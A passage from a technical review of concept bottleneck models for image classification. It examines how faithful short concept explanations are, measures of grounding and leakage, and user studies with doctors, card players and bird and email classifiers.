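| **Full score** | **4.8** | **3.4** |
| **Share of the score that the user doesn't see** | **79%** | **56%** |

The model outputs Savannah sparrow, but the five concepts shown for that species account for only 21% of its score. Someone who compared the short lists of concepts for the two species would expect the model to choose Le Conte's sparrow.

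Rescaling the top five to add up to 1, as Karadag and colleagues did for their raters, can hide the gap. If the largest Savannah contribution were 0.3, it would appear as 30% of the explanation but make up only 6% of the score. The raters could not see how much was missing, so their preferences don't reflect whether a short list accounts for the prediction.

Real explanations can be similarly spread out. Ramaswamy and colleagues give one for "bedroom" that uses 37 concepts, and the five largest weights make up only 40% of the total, ignoring plus and minus signs.

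Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, measured how often the concepts left out of a short explanation affect the prediction. When they kept only the five largest weights for each species in three existing CBMs for bird species, between 49% and 98% of the predictions changed. With their own model, which they had trained to use about five concepts per species, only 0.12% changed. A short list of concepts is therefore much more faithful if the model was trained to use only a few than if the list is shortened afterwards.

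Their measure of a model's size, the number of effective concepts, is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for each class. But limiting this number can leave too few concepts to cover a varied class, such as pineapples that may be peeled or growing in a field. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, instead count the concepts that contribute to a particular decision. If $u_1, u_2, \dots$ are the sizes of the contributions from largest to smallest, the number of contributing concepts is the smallest $n$ for which

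$$\sum_{s=1}^{n} u_s \ \ge\ 0.95 \sum_{s} u_s$$

The number of concepts needed to reach 95% of the score is averaged over images and classes. The Savannah score is 4.8, and 95% of that is 4.56. The top five concepts contribute 1.0, and the remaining 3.56 takes another 89 concepts, for a total of 94.

### How accurate short explanations are now

De Santis and colleagues also built a CBM that stays accurate with short explanations. They extract concepts that an ordinary network has already learned, use a language model to name them and label example images, and train a CBM on the result. The table compares its accuracy with that of the ordinary network and of label-free CBM, an earlier design whose concepts come from a language model. Both CBMs use an average of five contributing concepts:

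| Images | Ordinary network | New CBM | Label-free CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7% | 73.7% | 58.1% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 61.4% |

For birds and everyday objects, short explanations now reduce accuracy by about three or four percentage points. The drop is larger for skin lesions, where a doctor may need an explanation more. Each prediction is easy to read, but the full vocabulary is still long, with 278 concepts for birds and 2,648 for ImageNet. Anyone who wants to check the whole model has to go through all of them.

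Reducing the whole vocabulary is harder, and how much accuracy is lost depends on the task. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, put the most informative concepts first, avoid near-duplicates, and train one model to work with lists of several lengths. On a bird dataset, the model's accuracy was 40.9% with 8 concepts, 63.2% with 16, 71.8% with 32 and 73.2% with all 112, so a limit of 32 lowered accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points. On LAD, a dataset with 256 attributes, accuracy was 35.4% with 32 concepts and 97.9% with the full list.

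*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao et al., 2026) lets the number of concepts vary from image to image. Its model adds concepts in a fixed order and stops once it is confident enough. It needed two concepts to reach 90% confidence for a gorilla, but 14 to reach 95% for a polar bear. Concepts after the stopping point don't affect the prediction, whereas those left off a top-five list still can. On three of the six image datasets, the model reached 90% of its full-list accuracy with 27 concepts or fewer, but it needed 135 for skin lesions.

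High accuracy with few concepts doesn't guarantee that the concepts mean anything. In the model by Srivastava and colleagues, the training labels marked a concept as present only in images of classes already linked to it, so learning the concept was almost the same as learning the class. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the model's bird concepts with random words, it still nearly matched the ordinary network's accuracy with only one or two "concepts" per prediction. Their own model does better than random words when explanations are short, but loses most of this advantage at ten or more concepts.

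In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the concepts that annotators had marked in each photograph. The best classifier identified only 37.5% of the birds. This suggests that models with over 70% accuracy also use information that the named concepts don't express, which is another reason for caution about the bird results. However, 37.5% isn't a strict ceiling, because the annotations contain errors and a model may use details that a yes-or-no label leaves out.

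Short lists should also make models easier to correct. Chen and colleagues simulated a user who corrects concepts in order of importance and always knows the right value. Accuracy on birds rose to 88.7% after 16 concepts and 98.5% after 32. In the 112-concept version of the bird dataset, all photos of a species share the same labels, even for features that a given photo doesn't show. Real users would have to rely on what they can see, and Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants missed 39% of the concepts present when they had 16 to check and 43% when they had 32.

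## Whether a model's concepts mean what their names say

High accuracy is poor evidence that a concept matches its name, as De Santis and colleagues' test with random words showed. A model may report "striped chest: 0.9" because it recognised the species by its head and that species usually has a striped chest, which is a failure of grounding. The exact number may also carry extra information about the species, which is leakage. In both cases, the user sees the same plausible list and will assume that the model found stripes on the chest.

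### Concepts that depend on the wrong part of the image

In 2021, soon after Koh and colleagues revived CBMs, Margeloiu and colleagues examined these models with integrated gradients, a heatmap method. Alshami and colleagues cite this work as evidence that concepts can be weakly grounded, depending on parts of the image unrelated to their names.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, studied the problem by hiding parts of the picture. For each concept, they blacked out either the region it describes or the region of an unrelated concept. They then recorded how much the concept's value changed, on a scale from 0 to 1:

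| Images and model | Own region hidden | Unrelated region hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, standard CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds, label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Birds, concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Everyday scenes, standard CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |

For birds, hiding the region a concept describes affected the model's prediction of that concept about as much as hiding another region. The effect should have been much larger if the prediction depended on that region. In one example, blacking out the tail left the prediction for tail colour unchanged, because the model could infer it from the body or head.

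Such inferences are often good guesses, so training rewards them. Suppose that five other concepts each have a state that reveals the tail's colour with 95% certainty, and that each is in that state half the time. Raman and colleagues prove that a predictor can then ignore the tail and have an error rate of at most

$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s = 0.05 + 0.5^5 \approx 0.08$$

where $\alpha$ is the remaining uncertainty, $\beta$ is how often each concept is in its revealing state, and $s$ is the number of such concepts. The second term is the chance that none of the five is in that state, if they vary independently.

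More varied training data helps models predict concepts consistently. Raman and colleagues also measured the largest gap between a model's predicted values for a concept in two pictures where its true value was the same. For birds and everyday scenes, the average gap fell to 0.14 once the training set included half of the concept combinations found in the data.

Correlations between concepts may not be the full explanation. The researchers also drew simple pictures in which each position held either a square or a triangle, chosen independently. Their models identified every shape correctly, but altering pixels elsewhere in the picture could change a shape's concept value by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the deepest models. The researchers chose the alterations to maximize this change, and ordinary networks are vulnerable to similar attacks. The result is better evidence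 that the models are fragile than of what they rely on in normal use.

### How CBM-Bench measures grounding and leakage

Alshami and colleagues built CBM-Bench because most researchers still judge CBMs by accuracy alone. To measure grounding, they compute a heatmap for each concept and find the share of the heat that falls inside the region where annotators marked it:

$$\text{Grounding}_k = \frac{\sum_i m_i h_i}{\sum_i h_i}$$

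Here $h_i$ is the heat at pixel $i$ for concept $k$, with negative values set to zero, and $m_i$ is 1 inside the marked region and 0 outside. If a heatmap for "wing" has a total heat of 10 and 3 of that falls on the wing, the score is 0.3.

A second measure, semantic coherence, does not require marked regions. The researchers use another network, DINOv2, to describe the highlighted part of each image as a list of numbers. They compute the average similarity of these lists across all images that contain the concept, where 1 means that the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. A high score shows that the model highlights similar things each time, but they can be the wrong things. For example, a model that always highlighted the whole bird for "wing" could still score well.

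Leakage is the information about the label in a predicted concept beyond what the true concept contains:

$$\text{Leakage}_k = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(c_k, y) - I(c_k^*, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

$H(y)$ is the entropy of the label, meaning how uncertain we are about it before seeing any concepts. $I(c_k, y)$ is how much of that uncertainty the predicted value removes, and $I(c_k^*, y)$ is how much the true value removes. In this invented example, a model predicts "white throat" for 100 Savannah sparrows and 100 Le Conte's sparrows:

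| Birds | Number | True value | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savannah, white throat | 80 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Le Conte's, white throat | 20 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Savannah, no white throat | 20 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Le Conte's, no white throat | 80 | 0 | 0.1 |

With two equally common species, the entropy of the species is 1 bit. Knowing whether the throat is white lets us guess the species with 80% accuracy, which removes 0.28 bits of uncertainty. But each predicted value occurs in only one species, so the predictions remove all 1 bit of it. The leakage is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72.

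Every prediction is on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. A user would see nothing wrong, yet the final step could identify every bird from this one concept. If the model rounded the values to "yes" or "no" before passing them on, there would be no leakage.

### Accurate concepts with weak grounding

Alshami and colleagues tested six CBMs that learn from annotated concepts, all built on ResNet50. Three pass graded concept values to the final step, and three pass only "yes" or "no". These are the results for birds, with heatmaps from Grad-CAM:

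| Model | Concept values | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Grounding | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CBM | Graded | 95% | 70% | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| CEM | Graded | 96% | 73% | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| MCBM | Graded | 72% | 74% | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| AR-CBM | Yes or no | 96% | 72% | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| SCBM (amortised) | Yes or no | 96% | 73% | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| SCBM (global) | Yes or no | 96% | 73% | 0.34 | 0.51 |

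Raman and colleagues also tested CEM, a concept embedding model that represents each concept as a list of 16 numbers. An ordinary ResNet50 classified 73% of the birds correctly, so the models lost little or no accuracy by using concepts. Five of the six also predicted the concepts almost perfectly, yet no more than 40% of the heat fell in the marked region. The researchers list region sizes for these images only for whole birds. If they used those regions, most of the heat fell outside the bird.

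Grounding was weaker still for smaller parts. Scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.17 on PartImageNet, which marks parts of animals, vehicles and bottles, and from 0.06 to 0.07 on Pascal-Part, which marks finer parts such as eyes and paws. As a baseline, a heatmap spread evenly over the whole picture would score the share of the picture that the part covers. That baseline averages about 0.07 for PartImageNet and 0.05 for Pascal-Part over the part sizes that Alshami and colleagues list, so the models' heatmaps on Pascal-Part were barely better than no localisation.

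The coherence scores are harder to interpret because the researchers report no score for randomly chosen regions. Two patches from bird photographs may be fairly similar regardless of the model.

### The problem with using heatmaps as the test

These grounding scores depend on heatmaps, whose faithfulness is in doubt. A low score could mean that the concept depends on the wrong region, or that Grad-CAM failed to show the right one. Supporters of by-design models who reject heatmaps as unreliable explanations cannot consistently use them as evidence about concepts.

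Grad-CAM's usual grid of 7 by 7 cells is also too coarse for many of these parts, since each cell covers about 2% of the picture. More than half of the 89 parts in Pascal-Part cover less than that on average. Even if all the heat fell in the correct cell, much of it would lie outside the part.

Alshami and colleagues repeated the test with two pixel-level methods. The original CBM's score on birds was 0.28 with Grad-CAM, 0.65 with Guided Grad-CAM and 0.22 with a method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient. The ranking of the six models changed too. The rankings from Grad-CAM and the pixel-times-gradient method had a correlation of −0.03 on birds and −0.37 on Pascal-Part. The benchmark therefore can't show which model is best grounded, although all three methods gave low scores on both sets of object parts.

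CBM-Bench also includes a test without heatmaps. SUB, which Bader and colleagues introduced in 2025, consists of artificial bird pictures in which one feature replaces another, giving a species a combination it doesn't normally have. The six models detected the new feature in only 28% to 34% of the pictures and still marked the replaced one as present in 39% to 50%, as we would expect if they had memorised each species' usual features. Artificial pictures also differ from the training photographs in other ways, which may have lowered the scores. But SUB and the masking experiments by Raman and colleagues both suggest weak grounding without relying on heatmaps, so that conclusion is much better supported than any particular score.

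### What leakage does for accuracy

The yes-or-no models had almost no measurable leakage, while the graded ones had more, especially on the two sets of object parts. PartImageNet shows how much accuracy can depend on it. The dataset has 158 classes but only 40 parts, such as "quadruped head" and "car body", so many classes share the same parts. Alshami and colleagues trained a classifier on the true concepts and found that it could identify only about 12% of the images. The CBMs had concept accuracies of 98% or 99%, but very different label accuracies:

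| What the final step receives | Label accuracy on PartImageNet |
|---|---|
| True concepts | About 12% |
| Predicted concepts, yes or no (three models) | 9% to 10% |
| Predicted concepts, graded (three models) | 71% to 75% |
| Ordinary ResNet50, no concepts | 77% |

The named parts can't account for the difference between 12% and 75%. Some of the extra information, such as how clearly a tail is visible, may be harmless. But a list of correctly identified parts would not explain how a graded model distinguished one dog breed from another.

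The leakage score is calculated for one concept at a time, so it may understate this problem. A little extra information in each of 40 values can together be enough to identify the class. Putting more weight on concept accuracy during training reduced leakage on PartImageNet but had little effect on the bird data.

Tolerating leakage can be reasonable, because few lists of concepts include everything that separates the labels, and a model restricted to an incomplete list may be too inaccurate to use. A user might prefer a 75% accurate model with a partial explanation to a 10% accurate model with a complete one. This argument holds only if users know that the explanation is partial. It is weaker if they are supposed to correct the concepts, because changing a concept's value from 0.7 to 1 also erases any other information the final step was using from that value.

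Another option is to let the extra information affect the predicted label without passing through the concepts. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) describes such designs as more flexible but less interpretable. But the concept values no longer have to carry the extra information, and the designer can measure how much the prediction depends on information outside the concepts.

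### Models that produce a map for each concept

Two recent models address grounding by producing their own heatmap for each concept. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025), in *Show and Tell*, convert an ordinary network into a model called SALF-CBM:

1. A language model lists concepts for each class.
2. The software draws a red circle at each of 49 positions on a training image. At each position, CLIP, the network that matches images with text, scores how well every concept fits the circled area.
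3. A new layer learns to reproduce these scores from the original network's features, giving a 7 by 7 map for each concept.
4. The model averages each map into one value, and a final layer predicts the label from a small number of these values.

On ImageNet, SALF-CBM classified 75.3% of the images correctly, compared with 72.0% for Label-free CBM and 74.4% for the original network with a similarly sparse final layer. Benou and Riklin Raviv also compared SALF-CBM's maps with outlines of the main object in 4,276 images. The average overlap was 58.3%, compared with 53.3% for Grad-CAM and 55.8% for the best of the other heatmap methods. For this test, however, they trained the model with class names as its concepts. The result therefore shows that the maps can locate a whole object, such as a goose, but leaves open whether they can locate a part, such as its beak.

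In a test of SALF-CBM's concept names, 25 participants saw the five images with the highest values for each of 20 concepts. They rated, from 1 to 5, whether the images had something in common and whether the concept's name described it. They did the same for 20 output units of an ordinary ResNet50, with names assigned by an automatic tool. SALF-CBM's concepts scored significantly higher on both questions.

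These ratings show that the names seem right to people, but not that the concepts are faithful. Suppose a concept called "striped chest" actually detects Savannah sparrows. Its top five images would all show birds with striped chests, so participants would give it the highest rating. Participants saw whole images, so they couldn't judge whether the model had used the chest. A better test would show them sparrows with the stripes removed, along with the model's values for the concept.

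CBM-Bench is less favourable to SALF-CBM. Alshami and colleagues used 5,000 photographs of everyday scenes to check whether the regions highlighted for each concept looked alike or fell into distinct groups. The regions fell into distinct groups for 65% of SALF-CBM's concepts, the highest share among five models that learn without annotated concepts. SALF-CBM also had the lowest semantic coherence, at 0.16, compared with 0.35 for the best model. The share of concepts counted as split depends on a threshold the researchers chose, and one concept can legitimately cover things that look different. In a test with 45 people, this measure correlated at 0.51 with human judgements of whether a concept had several meanings.

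*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces the second model, which learns from annotated concepts. It combines its concept maps with a summary of the whole image to produce the values that predict the label. On RIVAL-10, a collection of photographs with outlines of 18 features such as horns and tails, it predicted 90.2% of the concepts correctly, compared with 85.7% for the best rival, CSS.

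The improvement in grounding was smaller than the paper suggests. SL-CBM's maps overlapped with the outlines by 16.2%, slightly less than the 17.1% for CSS. SL-CBM did better on a measure that ignores missed areas, with 44.6% of what it highlighted falling inside the outlines, against 39.3%. The other models don't produce maps, so Zhang and colleagues used Grad-CAM for them, which mixes differences between models with differences between heatmap methods. For whole objects, every model's overlap was below 0.2%, even when its label accuracy was almost perfect, so something may be wrong with the measurement.

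Zhang and colleagues also replaced predicted concepts with the true ones on bird images, which reduced SL-CBM's errors but made both rivals worse. This is good evidence, independent of heatmaps, that SL-CBM's concept values roughly match their names. SL-CBM's advantage may come from more accurate concept predictions rather than from its maps. It predicted 83.7% of the bird concepts correctly, against 69.4% and 59.2% for the rivals, so its final layer had learned from values much closer to the true ones.

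### Testing post-hoc concept methods

Post-hoc concept methods face a stricter test, because the network computes its label without them. Their concepts and importance scores must therefore add up to what the network actually does. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, check this by trying to recover the network's output from the explanation alone:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\, v_{ik}$$

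Here $v_{ik}$ is how strongly concept $k$ of class $i$ appears in the image, according to the explanation, and $\alpha_{ik}$ is the importance it assigns to that concept. The sum is the score the explanation implies for the class. After converting these scores into probabilities $\hat{p}_i$, they compare them with the network's own probabilities $p_i$:

$$\text{Error} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left|p_i - \hat{p}_i\right|$$

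If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the explanation implies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the error is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) / 2 = 0.2.

Kumar and Ahuja first tested the measure. An explanation made from the network's own final weights had an error of 0. The error rose to 0.86 with random importance scores, and to 0.88 when the concepts were random too. Two earlier measures failed this check. One gave a perfect score to the explanation with random importance scores. Under the other, predictions from the perfect explanation matched the network's top class on 9% of images, while predictions from the completely random one matched on 98%, because the measure trained an extra network that could make up for a bad explanation.

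They then tested seven methods that find concepts without annotations, using a ResNet50 that classifies objects and five concepts per class:

| Method | Agreed with the network's top class | Error in probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.93 |
| C-SHAP | 6.3% | 0.88 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.88 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.63 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.43 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.38 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.20 |

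Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. This includes HU-MCD, even though Grobrügge and colleagues found that people could recognise its concepts and match them to images. HU-MCD's explanations almost always favour the right class, but they misrepresent how strongly the network favours that class over the others.

The conclusion may be too harsh for some uses. Most of these methods find separate concepts for each class, using only images of that class. A user who wants to know why the network classified an image as a hornbill may not care whether the hornbill concepts are compatible with those for other classes. But part of the agreement for ICE, MCD and HU-MCD comes from leftover terms that no user can interpret. Adding more concepts steadily helped only MCD and HU-MCD, and the gains soon levelled off.

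The test covers only the network's last layer and doesn't apply to methods such as TCAV, which don't try to reconstruct the output. Kumar and Ahuja also criticise deletion tests, because blanking out one concept may disturb other concepts and create inputs unlike anything in the training data. This criticism applies to the concept weights in ConEx, which come from blanking out regions, and to some extent to the masking experiments by Raman and colleagues.

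A standard CBM would pass Kumar and Ahuja's test automatically, since its label is exactly such a sum. They write that by-design models therefore don't need checks for faithfulness, which is true of the step from concepts to label. CBM-Bench shows why the step from pixels to concepts still needs them. Post-hoc methods have problems at that step too. For example, Ramaswamy and colleagues derived almost unrelated vectors for the same named concept from two datasets.

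### A by-design model against LIME and Grad-CAM

One frequently relevant question is whether by-design explanations are more faithful than heatmaps. Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, report a clear win for their own model:

| Images | LIME | Grad-CAM | Their model, no concept labels | Their model, with concept labels |
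|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 34.2% | 76.9% | 90.9% | – |
| ImageNet | 29.4% | 47.5% | 59.7% | – |
| Animals | 46.2% | 75.0% | 79.3% | 83.3% |
| Birds | 27.7% | 43.5% | 61.5% | 62.6% |

The paper calls all of these figures "faithfulness", but they measure different things. For the paper's own model, the figure is how often a small classifier, trained for the task, predicts the true label from the concept values. For LIME and Grad-CAM, it is the network's accuracy on images altered according to the explanation. The network had never trained on such images, so its accuracy could be low even if the heatmap had identified exactly the right region.

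Accuracy is also a poor measure of faithfulness. If a network mistakes a wren for a sparrow, a faithful explanation should lead to "sparrow", but accuracy counts that as a failure. Sarkar and colleagues report that the concept classifier agreed with their model's prediction between 90% and 99% of the time. This agreement is a closer measure of faithfulness, but they give no equivalent for the heatmaps.

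Even high agreement doesn't show that the concepts produced the label, because an ordinary network makes the predictions, while a separate branch computes the concepts and is trained to agree with those predictions. The design resembles the later melanoma system, whose diagnosis no longer followed from its criteria. Sarkar and colleagues separated prediction from explanation to preserve accuracy.

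In the CIFAR-10 version, the concepts are also close to being labels. The model has ten concepts for ten classes, and the researchers observe that each concept captures features of a single class. A concept that responds to cats will predict "cat" very well but explain little. The comparison therefore gives almost no evidence that by-design explanations are more faithful than post-hoc ones. A fairer test would make the same changes to the same images for every model, then check how well each explanation predicted the change in that model's output.

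### Concepts that do not fit together

A set of concepts can fit a model's internal representation badly even when each concept is accurate and well grounded. Parisini and colleagues call one form of this "concept frustration" and introduce it with a thought experiment. A navigator who believes the Earth is flat uses two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole, and expects one to rise as the other falls. But diving into the ocean brings a traveller closer to both poles at once. Because the navigator has no concept of depth, the two distances seem to contradict each other.

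To detect such cases, the researchers compare a CBM's known concepts with features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the same data without being given any names. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a network's activations as combinations of a limited number of features. If $z$ is the similarity between two known concepts, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their similarities to an unnamed feature, the three are frustrated when

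$$\text{sign}(z) \neq \text{sign}(s_1 s_2)$$

Suppose the two distances have a similarity of −0.6, and each has a similarity of −0.5 to an unnamed feature that represents depth. The product of the last two similarities is +0.25. Its sign conflicts with the negative similarity between the distances, because the feature moves both distances in the same direction. The size of the product, 0.25, measures the frustration. For each pair of known concepts, the researchers keep the feature with the highest frustration, then average the frustration over all pairs.

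Parisini and colleagues' similarity measure gives more weight to directions that affect the predicted label when the network is unsure. In 50 simulations each of a round and a flat Earth, they correctly found more frustration on the round one with this measure (p = 0.005), but did not detect the difference with an ordinary similarity measure (p = 0.12). They also report detecting frustration in real language and image tasks. Adding the missing concept to the model rearranged its representations of the others and brought its concepts closer to the unsupervised features.

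In the thought experiment, the navigator, not the model, lacks a concept. Forcing the model to use only the two familiar distances would make its explanations look more human but worsen its account of the world. A dermatologist or birdwatcher frustrated by an unnamed feature might likewise find it useful to learn what the feature represents.

The autoencoder doesn't name that feature, so someone still has to work out what it is. The score also needs a baseline, because it uses only the most frustrating feature for each pair. A larger autoencoder has more features to choose from, so it could produce a higher score by chance, even if the list of concepts were complete.

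## Whether concept explanations improve people's decisions

A list of concepts can be incomplete or partly wrong and still help someone decide, especially if that person can correct it. Koh and colleagues only simulated such corrections, so their results don't show what happens when people make them. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) report what they describe as the first studies of people working on a task with a CBM.

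### Doctors and card players

In the first study, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology decided whether each of ten images showed a melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model gave a diagnosis and a value for each of 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and the doctors could change each value with a slider. Six of the doctors also saw heatmaps.

The doctors with heatmaps were right on 49 of 60 images (81.7%), and the others on 45 of 60 (75.0%). The p-value of 0.09 comes from a one-tailed test, which counts a difference in only one direction. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.18. The two groups agreed with the model about equally often (80.0% and 81.7%). Because every doctor had the concepts, the comparison can show whether heatmaps add anything to concepts, but not which of the two is better alone.

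The doctors with heatmaps also changed fewer concept values than those without, 11 compared with 82. Furby and colleagues suggest that the doctors had already learned enough about the model from the heatmaps. But two of the 12 doctors made almost 60 of the 93 changes, so the gap may reflect their individual habits.

In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played the card game Blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Its concepts described the cards, such as the total of the player's hand. One version of the model suggested the best move 98.9% of the time and the other 81.3%. Each of eight groups had 13 players. This table shows how often they chose the best move according to a strategy guide:

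| What the players saw | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Move, concepts and sliders (did not use the sliders) | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Move, concepts and sliders (used them) | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| All of these and heatmaps (did not use the sliders) | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| All of these and heatmaps (used the sliders) | 83.4% | 86.6% |

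Players who saw concepts without sliders did better than those who saw only the suggested move (p = 0.042, one-tailed). Players who used the sliders were not significantly more accurate than those who didn't, but only 23 of the 52 players with sliders moved one, so the rows that split this group each include only a few people. Heatmaps were associated with higher player accuracy when the model was less accurate and lower player accuracy when it was more accurate.

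### More agreement, but little more accuracy

Furby and colleagues use agreement with the model as a sign of trust, and find that players agreed with it more often when they used the sliders (86.7% of moves, against 77.1% without). Part of this increase comes from how the study counted agreement. Players who moved a slider had two chances to agree, because their move could match the model's suggestion from before or after the change. Players could also adjust the concepts until the model suggested the move they already had in mind, and agreement reached this way is little evidence that they trust the model.

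The doctors' results have a similar problem. They agreed with the model on 82% of the images where they left the sliders alone, and with its original diagnosis on 66% of those where they used them, which is close to the model's 70% accuracy. Furby and colleagues conclude that using the sliders helped the doctors match their trust to the model's accuracy. A simpler explanation is that doctors use the sliders when they already disagree with the model. Doctors who used the sliders were about as accurate (78.6%) as those who didn't (78.0%).

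The changes usually made the concept values more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's labels. Furby and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between human and model reasoning, because people may correct the concepts that matter to them while the model gives more weight to others. Only 14 of the doctors' 93 changes altered the diagnosis.

The mismatch is a plausible cause, but two others could produce the same result. Many of the players' changes were experiments, not corrections. The researchers counted a change as a correction if the player moved a concept once, nearly all the way to "present" or "absent", and only 83 of the 243 changes qualified. Leakage could also be involved, since correcting a concept erases any extra information in its value. The accurate Blackjack model predicted 99.8% of the concepts correctly, so its players had almost nothing to correct.

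Questionnaire ratings differed little between the groups. Players who used the accurate model without any explanation still rated the quality of its explanations at 0.74 out of 1 on average, and the highest group average was 0.78.

### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues, whose sparrow model was the opening example of a CBM, ran much larger studies. They had 363 people classify emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 others tell Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows. They expected people to be familiar with emails but to disagree about vague concepts such as "time pressure" and "operational tone". The sparrows were unfamiliar, but most people can see whether a chest has stripes. The email and sparrow models each used six concepts.

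Each participant classified ten items under one of four conditions: no support, the model's label only, the label with fixed concepts, or the label with concepts they could edit. The model classified eight of the ten items correctly, so anyone who always copied it would score 80%.

| | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
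| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

People shown concepts did not do significantly better than people shown only the label in either task. For birds, the two concept groups scored 82% and 83% and the label-only group scored 79%, differences well within chance (p = 1 and p = 0.637 after correction for multiple tests). Both concept groups did significantly better than people with no support, while the label-only group did not, but this does not show that concepts help more than a label. The estimates are imprecise enough that concepts could still have a real advantage of several points.

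Even if the concept groups had done clearly better, it would have been hard to attribute the difference to the model's explanations. They read instructions that defined each feature and the species it suggested, with pictures of where to look on the bird. The label-only group saw three example photographs of each species but received no such instructions. Participants in the concept groups could use the fact that stripes suggest a Savannah sparrow without looking at what the model detected. A fairer control group would get the label and the same instructions about features, but not the model's concept values.

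### When the model is wrong

The best result for concepts came from emails that the model misclassified. People with fixed concepts got 68% of these right, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's label (p = 0.047). However, people with no support did about as well as those with fixed concepts. The label had pulled people towards the model's mistakes, and the concepts seem to have offset this effect. Editable concepts did not significantly improve accuracy on these emails.

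The bird results look different. Three of the figures in the last column are estimates worked out from the overall averages:

| Birds | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and editable concepts | 89% | 60% |

Here, fixed concepts may have made people slightly easier to mislead than the label alone did. None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant, though the one between no support and fixed concepts comes close (p = 0.058). When the model was wrong, fixed concepts appeared to have opposite effects in the two tasks, so the email result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

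### The people who never edited a concept

Thirty of the 86 people who could edit the bird concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues left them out, the group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, significantly better than the 79% for the label alone (p = 0.049). They conclude that people have to engage with the model to get the full benefit.

Self-selection may bias this comparison. People who edit concepts are probably more careful in general, while the label-only group still included its less careful members. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that it is unlikely to explain the whole result, because excluding the non-editors in the email study did not produce a comparable improvement.

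The reply is only partly convincing, because the email results moved in the same direction. For emails, the editable group's odds of a correct answer rose from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of people with no support. For birds, they rose from 1.98 to 2.69 times. Self-selection would produce some rise in both tasks, and the rise could be larger for birds because a careful person gains a lot from a second look at the chest. Requiring everyone in the editable group to confirm or change each concept would avoid the problem, because nobody would have to be left out.

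Uneven exclusions probably also biased the bird study against concept explanations. Bogani and colleagues excluded 196 people for failing attention checks, 130 from the group with no support and nine from the group with editable concepts. The people who remained in the unsupported group were therefore probably more attentive than average.

Participants also did better on birds when they edited something (88%) than when they didn't (79%). For emails, the scores were nearly the same (82% with editing and 83% without). Editing may have helped with the birds, or people may have edited when a bird's features were easy to see and would have done well anyway.

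### What the edits show about shared perception

The edits are informative even if they didn't improve decisions, because they show whether people see the same features that the model reports. This table shows how often participants changed a concept, depending on whether the model had detected it correctly:

| | Wrong concepts changed | Correct concepts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 33% | 5% |
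| Emails | 22% | 9% |

These averages include the third of participants who never edited anything. Those who did edit caught roughly 50% of the model's mistakes about birds and overruled it roughly 8% of the time when it was right. They were much less selective about when they overruled it on emails.

Some of that difference comes from the concepts themselves. When two of the researchers labelled the test items independently, they agreed on 90% of the bird concepts but only 74% of the email concepts. If two people who know the definitions disagree about whether an email has an "operational tone", a participant who changes that concept is not clearly wrong.

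Bogani and colleagues renamed some of the dataset's bird concepts to make them easier to understand, but the new names don't always describe the same feature. The model learned "crested head" from birds labelled "brown crown", and "warm-coloured eyebrow" from birds labelled as having a buff nape (the back of the neck). A participant who looked for a tuft of feathers was checking for a feature the model had never learned to detect. Some of the concepts that participants corrected as wrong may therefore have been accurate for the feature the model had learned.

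People who can spot a wrong concept may still fail to draw the right conclusion about the model. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants did not seem to care whether a concept explanation suggested that an AI had used the background of a scene in its decision. A person can correct "striped chest" just by looking at the bird, but to judge whether a model relies on the right things, they need some idea of what it should rely on.

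### What the display left out

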